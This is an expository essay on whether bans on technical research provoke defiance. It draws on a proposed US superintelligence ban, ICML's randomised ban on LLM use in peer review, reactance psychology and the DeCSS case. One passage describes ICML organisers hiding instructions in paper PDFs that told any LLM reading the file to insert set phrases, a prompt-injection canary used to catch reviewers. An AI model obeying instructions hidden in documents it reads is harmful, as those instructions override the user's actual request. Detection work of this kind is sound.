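# Do bans on technical research provoke defiance among the researchers they target?

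## Bans, compliance and defiance: what has to be measured

A research ban is a rule that forbids or blocks a line of technical work. Governments, courts, funders and companies have imposed bans on work in encryption, human embryonic stem cells, dangerous pathogens and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Researchers have obeyed some bans, argued against others, and occasionally broken one in public to make a point. Do bans tend to provoke this public defiance, and if so, is it common enough to defeat them?

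The question has become a practical one for AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The article describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress but reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a bill with the same aim in Britain. Legislators drafting such bans need some idea of how researchers will respond, because a ban that draws more people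 into the work than it keeps out defeats its own purpose, but if the fear of defiance is mostly unfounded, giving way to it means losing a rule that would have worked.

### Kinds of ban and kinds of response

Bans differ first in how they are imposed. The superintelligence bill would work by statute and criminal penalty. A court can order a particular person to stop publishing a particular program. A funding condition leaves the work lawful but withdraws the money, as the US government did in 2001 with research on human embryonic stem cells. Export controls once put encryption software in the same legal category as tanks, so an American needed a licence to publish source code abroad. Contracts and terms of service bind only those who agree to them. A safeguard built into an AI model makes it refuse certain requests, whatever the user has agreed to. Any of these may be a moratorium, a ban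 its makers intend to lift. Researchers sometimes impose one on themselves, as influenza scientists did in January 2012 for experiments on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The consequences of disobedience range from a prison term to the trouble of rewording a prompt, so a finding about one kind of ban can be applied to another only with care.

The responses vary at least as much. Some researchers accept the rule. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, forbade many of its 2026 peer reviewers to use large language models (LLMs). Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy was the reason reviewers most often gave for not using one. Others avoid more than the rule covers. In early 2025, news reports described a list of words that US agencies were flagging in research documents and grant applications. The list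 banned nothing outright, but Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found in *Science under Threat?* that economists at universities dependent on federal money then used those words less in writing about gender, race and the environment.

Protest is lawful, and researchers who protest against a ban may still obey it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the superintelligence bill on the day it was announced, while accepting that a temporary pause might be necessary. Researchers can also challenge a rule in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the US government over the licence it required for his encryption code, and a federal district court ruled in his favour in 1996. AI laws will probably face similar challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how US rules that restrict the release of models or classify AI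 research could violate the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

Displacement moves the work to another country, funder, employer or tool. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) showed in *Growing Stem Cells* that after the 2001 funding limits, much of the American contribution to stem cell research came from scientists with partners abroad. Researchers may instead drop the subject, which stops the work. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that US-based scientists caught up in the tensions with China lost federal funding and switched topics more than a control group did. Others keep the work but change its appearance. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, concludes from eight years of Chinese publication records that research-security rules did not suppress collaboration in sensitive fields, because scientists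 kept their partners and adjusted the form and language of the partnership.

That leaves violation, which may be concealed or open. The ICML reviewers who used an LLM despite the ban concealed their use. After the film industry went to court against DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, people copied it onto many websites and wanted everyone to see them do it.

### Anger, violation and backfire

People who say that a ban "provokes defiance" may mean that it angers researchers, that it leads some of them to break it, or that it backfires, producing more of the forbidden activity than there would have been without it. The first can be true without the other two, as when an angry researcher signs an open letter but complies. The psychological theory of reactance, which concerns the urge to restore a threatened freedom, applies most directly to the anger. How far that anger leads to action is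 a separate question.

People also break rules without being angry about them. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers whether any of their LLM use had been inappropriate. Those who admitted that some of it was, or might have been, commonly blamed an excessive workload, lack of time and uncertainty about what counted as inappropriate. This is rule-breaking, but hardly defiance in the sense of doing something because it is forbidden.

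Backfire is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that A people would do the work if there were no ban. The ban deters D of them. It also provokes P others, who would otherwise have left the work alone. The number who do the work under the ban is then

A − D + P

and the ban backfires only if P is greater than D.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 would do a certain kind of work without a ban. A ban deters 120 of them and provokes 30 others into taking it up, so 200 − 120 + 30 = 110 people do the work under the ban. The ban has provoked defiance, but it has also cut the number of people doing the work by 45 percent.

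| Group | Without the ban | Under the ban | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeterred | do the work | do the work | 80 |
| Deterred | do the work | do not | 120 |
| Provoked | do not | do the work | 30 |
| Uninvolved | do not | do not | 770 |

Of the 110 who break the rule, 80 had their reasons before it existed, so it would be wrong to treat most of the violations as a revolt against the ban. P is also an imperfect measure of defiance. It includes people who first hear of the work through news of the ban and try it out of curiosity, without any resentment. And if an undeterred researcher works twice as hard out of spite, the formula misses the extra effort because it counts people, not output.

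D and P are also hard to measure separately. An experiment that compared a field under a ban with an identical field without one would show 110 people doing the work in the first and 200 in the second. The difference, 90, is D minus P. That result is consistent with 90 people deterred and nobody provoked, but also with the extreme case in which the ban stops all 200 and brings in 110 newcomers. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, address the general problem, which is familiar from medical trials. An average effect limits how many people an intervention could have pushed the wrong way, but doesn't determine the exact number. They show that the way an experimenter randomises the subjects provides some further evidence, though they call it weak. The net figure is enough for most policy purposes, but not when the people provoked behave differently from those they replace.

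### When one copy is enough

Some banned work does harm or good in proportion to how many people do it, while other work only has to succeed once. After one person has published a decryption program or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone else can have a copy and nobody can recall it. For work of this second kind, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one person publishes.

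Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 200 researchers independently has a 1 percent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 110 researchers it is about 67 percent, so a ban that removes almost half the people removes less than a quarter of the risk. But the provoked researchers are presumably keener to publish than the rest, since publicity is often the point of defiance. If each of those 30 has a 10 percent chance of publishing and each of the 80 undeterred researchers still has a 1 percent chance, the chance of a release is about 98 percent, which is higher than it was before the ban even though fewer people are doing the work.

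A ban can fail even when it angers no one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take some initiative alone. If each acts on personal judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because the member who judges it most favourably effectively decides for the group. A ban may therefore fail even if it persuades nearly everyone, because one researcher who sincerely disagrees can still do the work.

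The number of researchers who defy a ban does matter when the work needs a large team or expensive equipment. Training a frontier AI model takes a large staff and a data centre, so thirty resentful people cannot do it in their spare time. The same amount of defiance therefore poses quite different risks to a ban on building such a model and a ban on publishing one that already exists.

### Why the record misleads

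Much of what people believe about bans and defiance comes from stories, which over-represent defiance. In the 1990s, opponents of encryption controls printed algorithms on T-shirts, and historians still mention it. A graduate student who read the same regulations and chose another thesis topic would have left no such story. Researchers can detect that kind of compliance only by comparing groups. Rohner and colleagues compared economists at universities that rely heavily on federal funding with those at less dependent ones, and found a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the share of papers using the flagged words in a sensitive context. In their author-level analysis, the effect shrinks to about half that size and is no longer statistically significant when they classify each economist only by his or her own university.

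The best-known cases of censorship are known because they backfired. The "Streisand effect", the standard name for attempts at censorship that spread what they were meant to hide, dates to 2003, when the singer Barbra Streisand sued for $50 million to have an aerial photograph of her Malibu house removed from an environmental activist's website. She lost, and the coverage brought the site more than a million visitors, as *Censorship is Futile* (2014) recounts. Requests that website owners quietly grant get much less attention, which can distort estimates of how often bans backfire. Suppose 5 of 100 bans backfire, and writers cover 80 percent of those but only 4 percent of the rest. The literature will then contain about four of each, and even a careful reader of all of it will conclude that bans backfire half the time.

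Measuring too early can also distort the result. In September 2022 the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) recorded a seven-fold spike in searches for the forum and a doubling of traffic to its main domains the next day. The surge in attention fell sharply within days. A study that stopped measuring at the end of the first weekend would have found that Cloudflare's decision had clearly backfired.

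Settling whether a ban produced compliance or defiance requires a comparison with similar people under no ban, and few cases offer one. The stem cell limits offer a rough one. ITIF (2012), a US think tank, cites Furman and colleagues' finding that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they expected. Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 offers another, although it removed a tool rather than forbidding a subject. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of publishing a software release fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while broader measures of output showed no clear change. Over the same days, Italians searched more for virtual private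 networks, which can disguise a user's location, and used the anonymity software Tor more. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the immediate loss of productivity at 8.7 percent. It noted that all such estimates share a weakness, because the search figures cover every internet user in the country and nobody could see which developers had got round the block. Those who did had presumably wanted ChatGPT before the ban too, so the ban would have failed to deter them rather than provoked them.

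The ICML conference came closest to running a proper experiment, and its subjects were AI researchers. Among reviewers who had said they would accept either rule, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to a ban on LLMs and 912 to a policy that allowed limited help, such as polishing text. Kim and colleagues then ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 48.2 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. D therefore exceeded P by about 13 reviews in every 100, which means the ban partly worked and did not backfire.

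Estimates of how many reviewers broke the ban depend heavily on how violations are measured. The organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper, telling any LLM that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban, and led to the rejection of 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed to the rule. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) conceded that this method might catch only the most careless reviewers, who pasted an LLM's answer straight into the form. In a later anonymous survey, which excluded the people already caught, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, against 91.5 percent of those allowed to. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, and many had chosen their policy, so the gap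 between the two figures does not measure the ban's effect. Pangram, an AI detector that makes mistakes, found signs of AI in about half of the reviews under the ban. Counting only the reviewers who were caught would have missed most of the violations, and even a full count of violations would not have shown that the ban reduced LLM use.

The conference never placed under the ban any reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy. This gap matters more than the imperfect detectors, because the experiment left out the people with the most reason to resent the ban, the group in which one would first look for defiance.

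## Psychological reactance and its limits

A psychologist would expect the reviewers missing from the ICML experiment to resent a ban on LLMs the most, based on the theory of psychological reactance that the American psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. Unlike the popular idea that people want whatever they can't have, the theory predicts resistance only under certain conditions. Later experiments found circumstances in which a ban makes people like the rule more.

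### Brehm's theory

The theory starts with a freedom, by which Brehm meant something specific that a person believes he or she can do. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of six decades of research (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), the person has to know about the freedom and feel able to exercise it. A machine-learning researcher who is currently able to publish a model's weights has such a freedom. A virologist who has needed a licence for a certain experiment since graduate school arguably never had the freedom to run it without one, so she loses no freedom when the licensing rule is renewed.

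The strength of reactance depends partly on how much the threatened freedom matters to the person. Brehm expected reactance to be strongest when nothing else could satisfy the same need. Taking a dish from a hungry person with no other food should provoke more reactance than taking it from someone with plenty of other food, though few researchers have tested this prediction. By the same reasoning, a ban on one technique should provoke more reactance in a scientist who has built a career on it than in a colleague who uses it twice a year.

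Experiments have also shown that more severe threats to a freedom arouse more reactance. Advice or social pressure threatens a freedom, while an outright ban eliminates it. Brehm's theory does not require any injustice, unlike the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's theory of defiance, in which defiance depends on whether people think a punishment is unfair.

A threat to one freedom can also imply threats to others. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this on 99 women taking introductory psychology at Duke University. Each student gave her opinion on 15 issues and then learned that she would write short essays on five of them, with another student in a separate room choosing which side both should argue. The notes giving these choices actually came from the experimenters and always assigned the student the side she already favoured.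 A third of the students received a polite note proposing that side "if it's all right with you", and the rest received an announcement that the other student had decided. Half of the students in this second group expected such an announcement only for the first essay, and half expected one for all five.

Students who received the polite note became more convinced of their existing opinion, by an average of 1.37 points on a 31-point scale. Those who expected a single order hardly moved. Those who expected five orders moved 4.17 points away from their original opinion after a stranger told them to defend it. They rated the stranger about as likeable and competent as the other students did, so simple dislike is a poor explanation. The result calls for some caution because Brehm and Sensenig had looked for the same effect of implied threats two years earlier, in an experiment on choosing pictures,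 and had not found it. Still, it suggests why scientists might object to a narrow rule. They may care little about the one experiment an agency forbids but worry a great deal about what it could forbid next.

Reactance is the motive to regain a restricted freedom. The direct way is to do what is forbidden. Rosenberg and colleagues give the standard example, reporting that underage college students drank more after the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by encouraging others to do what they themselves cannot, or vent their anger by attacking whoever imposed the restriction. The response may even affect behavior unrelated to the original rule. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021), a study of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in Germany and the United States, found that reactance to the mandate could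 lower people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective measures.

A scientist could express reactance without breaking a ban by cheering on a colleague abroad, denouncing the agency or refusing to help with a voluntary safety scheme. A regulator who counted only violations would miss these responses. If every attempt to recover the freedom fails, people may stop feeling reactance and instead feel a loss of control that resembles learned helplessness.

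Brehm and Sensenig thought that reactance more often weakens an attempt at influence than reverses it, because the message may be convincing, the source may be an expert, or the issue may not matter much to the person. For example, reactance might reduce the number of researchers a ban deters from 120 to 90 without bringing anyone new into the work, which would make the ban less effective but not counterproductive.

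### Measuring anger and negative thoughts

Brehm considered reactance impossible to measure directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, such as how much more attractive an option became once people could not choose it. In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen proposed a direct measure that is now widely used. They treated reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts that are too intertwined to separate.

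Researchers measure reactance with a short questionnaire. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, had viewers rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them feel, and whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The average of these seven ratings was the reactance score. Four further statements measured the perceived threat to freedom, among them "The message tried to make a decision for me." In the model, people first perceive a threat, then feel anger and have negative thoughts. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler et al., 2015) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 20 studies, which supported the model combining anger and negative thoughts over models with only one of them.

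But Brehm defined reactance as a motive, and the questionnaire has no items about wanting to do the forbidden thing. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, note that the motivational part of the theory is still largely an assumption. Sittenthaler and others also objected that nobody had tested the measure much beyond students and persuasive messages. They developed a replacement, the Salzburg State Reactance Scale, which also measures aggressive intentions.

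A scale that counts critical thoughts as reactance will probably overstate reactance among scientists, because they criticise arguments for a living. Suppose a cryptographer is annoyed by a draft rule that would accidentally outlaw routine security testing. She would score high on both anger and negative thoughts. Yet she may have no desire to defy anyone, and her objection would disappear if the drafters corrected the clause. The statements about threatened freedom help only a little, since she would truthfully agree that the rule restricts her.

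Average scores can also hide a small group that reacts strongly. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which messages calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory, rather than voluntary, raised reactance only among participants already prone to it. Psychologists disagree about whether this proneness is a stable personality trait. If it is, a ban could infuriate a few people even if it left most of a field unmoved, which matters a great deal when a single leaked copy is enough to defeat the ban.

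### How large the effects are

Most of the evidence concerns messages. Experimenters typically compare how readers respond to a version with words such as "must" and a version with words such as "perhaps". *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health communication with 10,658 participants. Its findings broadly fitted the expected sequence, in which threatening language makes people feel that their freedom is at risk, this feeling produces reactance, and reactance makes the message less persuasive. But the results varied widely between studies, and they differed by type of sample and by participants' age and gender. The link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak (Petrova, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, 2026).

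Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, estimate the size of each link by combining 146 effect sizes from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other.

| Relationship | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening language and anger | .21 | 4.4% |
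| Threatening language and negative thoughts | .17 | 2.9% |
| Anger and persuasion | –.23 | 5.3% |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | –.18 | 3.2% |
| Gain or loss framing and reactance | –.02 | under 0.1% |

The last row compares two kinds of messages, those about the benefits of complying and those about the drawbacks of not complying. The difference was not statistically significant.

The correlation of –.23 between anger and persuasion is modest but not negligible. If both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average anger will be less persuaded than average, compared with 43 of every 100 people with below-average anger. The effect of the wording is much smaller. If threatening language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between the language and persuasion would be about .21 × –.23, or –.05. Negative thoughts presumably strengthen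 this effect, but part of their contribution is already counted because they overlap with anger.

Anger may also affect persuasion less than the link between them suggests. Experimenters randomly assigned the wording, so they can conclude that forceful language caused anger, but they did not randomly assign who became angry. A heavy drinker who has no intention of cutting down may resent a leaflet about alcohol, but might have ignored it even without the resentment.

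None of these figures shows that people did the reverse of what they read. Hong Kong Baptist University nevertheless announced in *Ditch the directives*, its press release about Li and Shi's work, that forceful language drives audiences to do "the exact opposite of what is requested". A negative correlation means only that angrier people were less persuaded, and everyone could still have moved towards the advice, with the angrier people moving less. Research on climate communication illustrates the difference. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) concluded in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* that telling people about the scientific consensus may provoke reactance among conservatives, but they found no meta-analytic evidence that it backfires.

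There is even less evidence about behaviour. Both meta-analyses group different outcomes together as persuasion, so their main figures do not separate what people did from what they thought. Petrova describes the outcomes in Ma and colleagues' analysis as agreement with the message and the intention to change.

Even when people are angry, they don't always intend to act. In *The reactive spiral*, Siegel and Rosenberg (2024) had some of their 130 participants complete a writing task that was designed to arouse reactance but unrelated to their university. Everyone then read about a restriction affecting them at the university. When the restriction was severe, those who had done the provoking task were angrier about it and thought worse of the policy, but they were not significantly more inclined to contact the university's president. A further analysis suggested an indirect effect, in which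 the extra anger and negative attitudes went with a stronger intention to complain. But a letter to the president is a mild form of protest, and participants only had to say whether they meant to write one.

A few studies have come closer to measuring behaviour. *Does preference for self‐reliance moderate associations of health‐related social control* (2026) reports daily data on heart patients and people giving up smoking. On days when a partner or someone else pressured them, both groups were more likely to show above-average levels of behaviour the researchers classed as reactance. The heart patients also exercised less on those days, but the smokers were neither more nor less likely to abstain. These are associations, and families may well push hardest on days when a patient is already slacking.

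*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (2026) uses vaccination records and attributes an increase in COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States to executive orders that banned proof-of-vaccination requirements. That would fit reactance theory if some people had been refusing the vaccine because they might be compelled to take it, but they may also have trusted the politicians who signed the orders.

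### Bans that people accept

Psychologists have also documented the opposite response, called rationalisation. People who are stuck with something often persuade themselves that it isn't so bad. *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, a report from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people who were told that their right to emigrate would be restricted responded by defending their country's system. For decades, some researchers had predicted that people would resent a new restriction, while others had predicted that they would come to accept it.

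Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They first had 76 undergraduates read that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

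Students who read that a law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than students who read about no law. Those who read that a law was probable viewed them less favourably than the no-law group, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Both effects appeared only among students who drove often, with standardised sizes of 0.41 when the law was certain and –0.40 when it was probable.

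The result may have a simpler explanation. People may assume that a law certain to pass is sensible, but take the mention of a vote as a sign that somebody objects to it. Laurin and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 258 American adults, about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India. If participants were only judging whether the ban was a good idea, the country should have made little difference.

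The certainty of the ban made a large difference. Participants who thought a ban in their own country was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who thought it was only probable said that it mattered more. A ban in India produced neither response. Laurin and colleagues also varied the chance that officials would reject the law, describing it to some participants as quite small and to others as reasonable. Reactance was about the same in both groups. On this evidence, even a small chance that a ban will be rejected is enough to make people resist it instead of accepting it.

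The studies are small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. They measured opinions within minutes of the news and did not observe participants' driving. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect. They suggested that some might be too abhorrent, such as an announcement that the state would arrange all marriages from now on.

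Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but the experiments varied only the certainty that a law would pass. Under this definition, a rule isn't absolute if it has exceptions, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. Most restrictions on research fail to be absolute in at least one of these ways, and a moratorium is temporary by definition. Whether people resent a temporary ban more than a permanent one is still a guess. They might resent it less, since a scientist can wait out a pause.

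Schumpe and Leander connect the 2012 results to Brehm's later theory of effort. People put little effort into a goal that is very easy to reach and none into one that has become impossible, so motivation peaks somewhere in between. If this applies to bans, people should react most strongly to a rule they could get around with some effort, and only weakly to one that is trivial or impossible to get around.

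In a follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) studied how attention affects people's responses to restrictions. Participants accepted restrictive policies and played down the freedom they had lost when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were partly occupied with other things. Reactance appeared only when the experimenters had them focus on the restriction with their full attention. Laurin and colleagues concluded that acceptance and reactance come from two different processes. This may help explain why people live with so many rules without resenting them, since they rarely give a rule their full attention.

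### Before and after a rule takes effect

If uncertainty feeds resistance, some of the anger should fade once a rule is in force. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports this decline, based on survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more.

The survey asked Europeans in 26 countries about smoking bans in 2005 and again in 2006. Between the two rounds, Belgium, Scotland and Spain banned smoking in indoor workplaces. Average opposition fell by 6 percent in Belgium and 17 percent in Scotland but did not fall significantly in Spain, according to Faunalytics' summary of the research, *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. The researchers suspected that the argument continued in Spain because its ban was partial and more permissive. Three countries are too few to establish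 this, but the pattern is consistent with Laurin and colleagues' view that an incomplete restriction invites resistance.

For the experiments, the team recruited people in Britain and Germany. Half read that a policy would begin in a year, and half that it had begun a year ago. The policies included taxes on cars, alcohol and meat, compulsory vaccination, a motorway speed limit and a ban on commuting by car. Participants were less angry with the government when the policy was already in place, whether or not they supported vaccination or speed limits in general. Overall, their resistance was 16 percent lower. On a six-point scale, that would be a fall from, say, 3.5 to about 2.9, which still leaves a good deal of resistance.

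Granulo and his co-authors attribute the decline to a shift in what people think about. Before a change, people dwell on what they personally will lose. Afterwards, they think less about those losses and can more easily see the benefits to society, as Böhm explained in the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In one experiment, participants who read about a future ban on commuting by car reported thinking more about personal losses than those who read about an existing one. In another, writing about such losses made people more resistant, and in a third, reading about the intended benefits made them less resistant.

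This account differs from the one Laurin and colleagues gave. Their students welcomed a speed limit that was certain but had not yet taken effect, so certainty was enough, without any experience of living under the law. Granulo and his colleagues compared future policies with existing ones, and participants may have thought a policy due in a year could still be cancelled. Both explanations could be right, and both imply that resistance will peak while a rule is still a proposal. If so, a government that used open letters against a draft research ban to predict later opposition would overestimate it.

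Studies of real policies provide some evidence for this. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* (2026), which covers measures such as lower speed limits and pedestrian streets in Britain, reports that support sometimes rose or opposition fell after the measures were introduced. This did not happen in every social group, and relatively few studies had collected data afterwards.

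### From drivers to researchers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or the general public, and concerns health advice, traffic rules and taxes. Rosenberg and colleagues' review describes no study that measured reactance in scientists or engineers. The ICML experiment recorded what AI researchers did under a ban, but not whether the ban made them angry. Any claim about reactance among researchers is therefore an extrapolation, and could overstate or understate the effect.

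Researchers can be expected to show more reactance than drivers because the freedom matters more to them. Laurin and colleagues found reactance only among frequent drivers, and few drivers' reputation and income depend on how fast they may drive. In a pilot study that Schumpe and Leander describe, pointing out the harm in a behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to engage in it and highly committed people more willing. This was only a pilot, and it tested warnings rather than bans, but a scientist who has spent fifteen years on a technique would count as highly committed.

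Researchers will also pay close attention to a new rule on their own subject, which is the condition under which the 2013 experiments produced reactance. They will read the rule, discuss it with colleagues and sometimes take it to a lawyer. Their personal losses may not fade as they do for a smoker who gets used to stepping outside. A scientist whose speciality has become illegal loses grants, papers and students for years, so the decline that Granulo and his co-authors observed could be much slower, or might not happen.

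Research bans often look contestable, too. Daniel Bernstein fought the encryption rules in court and won. The Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence still has to get through Congress. Laurin and colleagues' results don't show that such a bill would provoke strong reactance, because the laws in their experiments were all likely to pass and this one is not. Nobody knows how people respond to a ban with a 5 percent chance of passing. If the chance is low enough, they may ignore it.

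People feel reactance only over freedoms they expected to have, and many researchers are used to restrictions because ethics committees, export licences and laboratory safety rules are part of their training. Schumpe and Leander argue that people lose interest in a forbidden activity when a substitute serves the same goal. Scientists who want hard problems and good publications can often find them elsewhere, and US-based scientists affected by the tensions with China did switch topics more than their peers. Someone whose goal is to build one particular system, however, has no such substitute.

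The purpose of the rule may also matter. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues excluded studies of prosocial behaviour, such as organ donation, so that the motives in their sample would be comparable. The studies they kept tested health messages meant to benefit the recipient. Most research bans require scientists to give something up for the safety of others, so they have more in common with the excluded studies. A virologist who agrees that an experiment is dangerous may accept a ban on it more readily than a smoker accepts advice to quit, but one who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the ban only as a loss.

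Job security could matter too. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that people reacted most against a controlling message when they had felt safe and certain beforehand. Those who had felt uncertain responded similarly to controlling and supportive messages. If this holds in universities, tenured professors will react more strongly against a new rule than postdoctoral researchers on one-year contracts, and surveys of senior scientists will overstate the anger in a field.

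The setting of the experiments also raises doubts. In *Do As I Say and You're a Great Guy!*, Lau and Baumeister (2021) had a teammate make a silly but friendly request during a group task. The 94 participants who met the teammate in person showed no reactance and approved of the teammate. In two online versions, with 218 and 102 participants, people felt restricted and resisted. Many reactance experiments take place online, so they may find more reactance than occurs in person. But researchers are more likely to learn of a ban by email than from a colleague in person, so the online results may still apply to them.

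A ban with prison terms is more like a coercive threat than a leaflet about sugar, and political scientists have studied such threats between states. Powers and Altman (2023) apply reactance theory to them. A government that receives a threat often becomes more determined to resist, even though the added harm it could suffer should make it less willing. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this effect provocation and attribute it to reputation and honour, since a government that gives way in public may look weak. They also consider explanations other than provocation. The target may have been more determined all along than observers realised, or the threat may have revealed something new about the side that made it.

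Some of the people who break a research ban would have done the work anyway, and others are merely curious. A programmer who posts forbidden code under her own name may be angry, but she is also showing her peers that she does not back down. A questionnaire about irritation and unfavourable thoughts could not distinguish between these motives.

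## DeCSS and the copying of banned code

The people who copied DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, often explained their motives to reporters and sometimes under oath. Their campaign is a standard example of a ban that backfired. It also led to two long lawsuits, in which both sides produced evidence of how widely the program had spread.

### The program and its makers

American film studios began selling DVDs in early 1997 and encrypted nearly all of them with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. A master key stored in the player unlocks a second key on the disc, which unlocks a third, which unlocks the film. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), an industry body, licensed about 400 master keys to manufacturers, who had to keep the keys secret and could not make players that copied the decrypted film.

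In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms took apart a licensed DVD player and worked out the CSS algorithm and keys. This account comes from *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the August 2000 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in the main American case. Johansen testified that he wanted a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system. DeCSS ran only on Windows because, he said, Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs. Judge Lewis Kaplan did not believe that Linux was the only reason, and concluded that Johansen saw cracking CSS as an end in itself and a way to show his talent.

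Neither motive was a reaction to suppression, because nobody had yet tried to suppress DeCSS. Norwegian prosecutors later charged Johansen, and the courts acquitted him in 2003.

### What section 1201 forbids

The studios relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in October 1998. Section 1201(a)(1) forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) concerns tools. It forbids anyone to make, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a technology that meets any one of these tests:

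- its main purpose, in design or production, is to circumvent an access control;
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention;
- the person offering it markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

A companion provision, section 1201(b), covers tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as the right to prevent copying. Circumvention includes decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority. The defendants in New York argued that CSS was too weak to count as an effective control. Kaplan replied that the statute covers any measure that normally requires authorised information or an authorised process to gain access, even if an expert can easily break it. He pointed out that the defendants' reading would limit the law's protection to measures that nobody could break.

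The statute has narrow exceptions for reverse engineering to make programs work together, for encryption research and for security testing. A researcher who relies on the encryption exception must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. Some security researchers withheld work rather than test these limits. The statute also states that it does not affect fair use or diminish free speech. In an appeal brief published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001), lawyers for the New York defendants complained that Kaplan had ignored both clauses.

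Under section 1201(a)(2), a person who posts a decryption program can be liable even if nobody uses it to copy a film. In New York, the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that anyone had decrypted a particular film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet.

### The lawsuits

The industry began by sending letters. A lawyer for the studios said in a declaration published by the EFF (1999) that his firm started writing to internet providers and site administrators on about 4 November 1999. In a February 2000 opinion archived by Tech Insider, Kaplan wrote that such demands had removed "a considerable share" of the known copies, but many other sites refused to comply.

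Eight studios then sued Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, and two other people, who settled. On 20 January 2000 Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction against posting DeCSS, and Corley took the program off the magazine's website. But he kept his links to other sites that offered it and asked readers around the world to post copies. He called this "electronic civil disobedience". Nobody claimed that this broke the letter of the injunction, but Kaplan thought Corley was trying to defeat its purpose.

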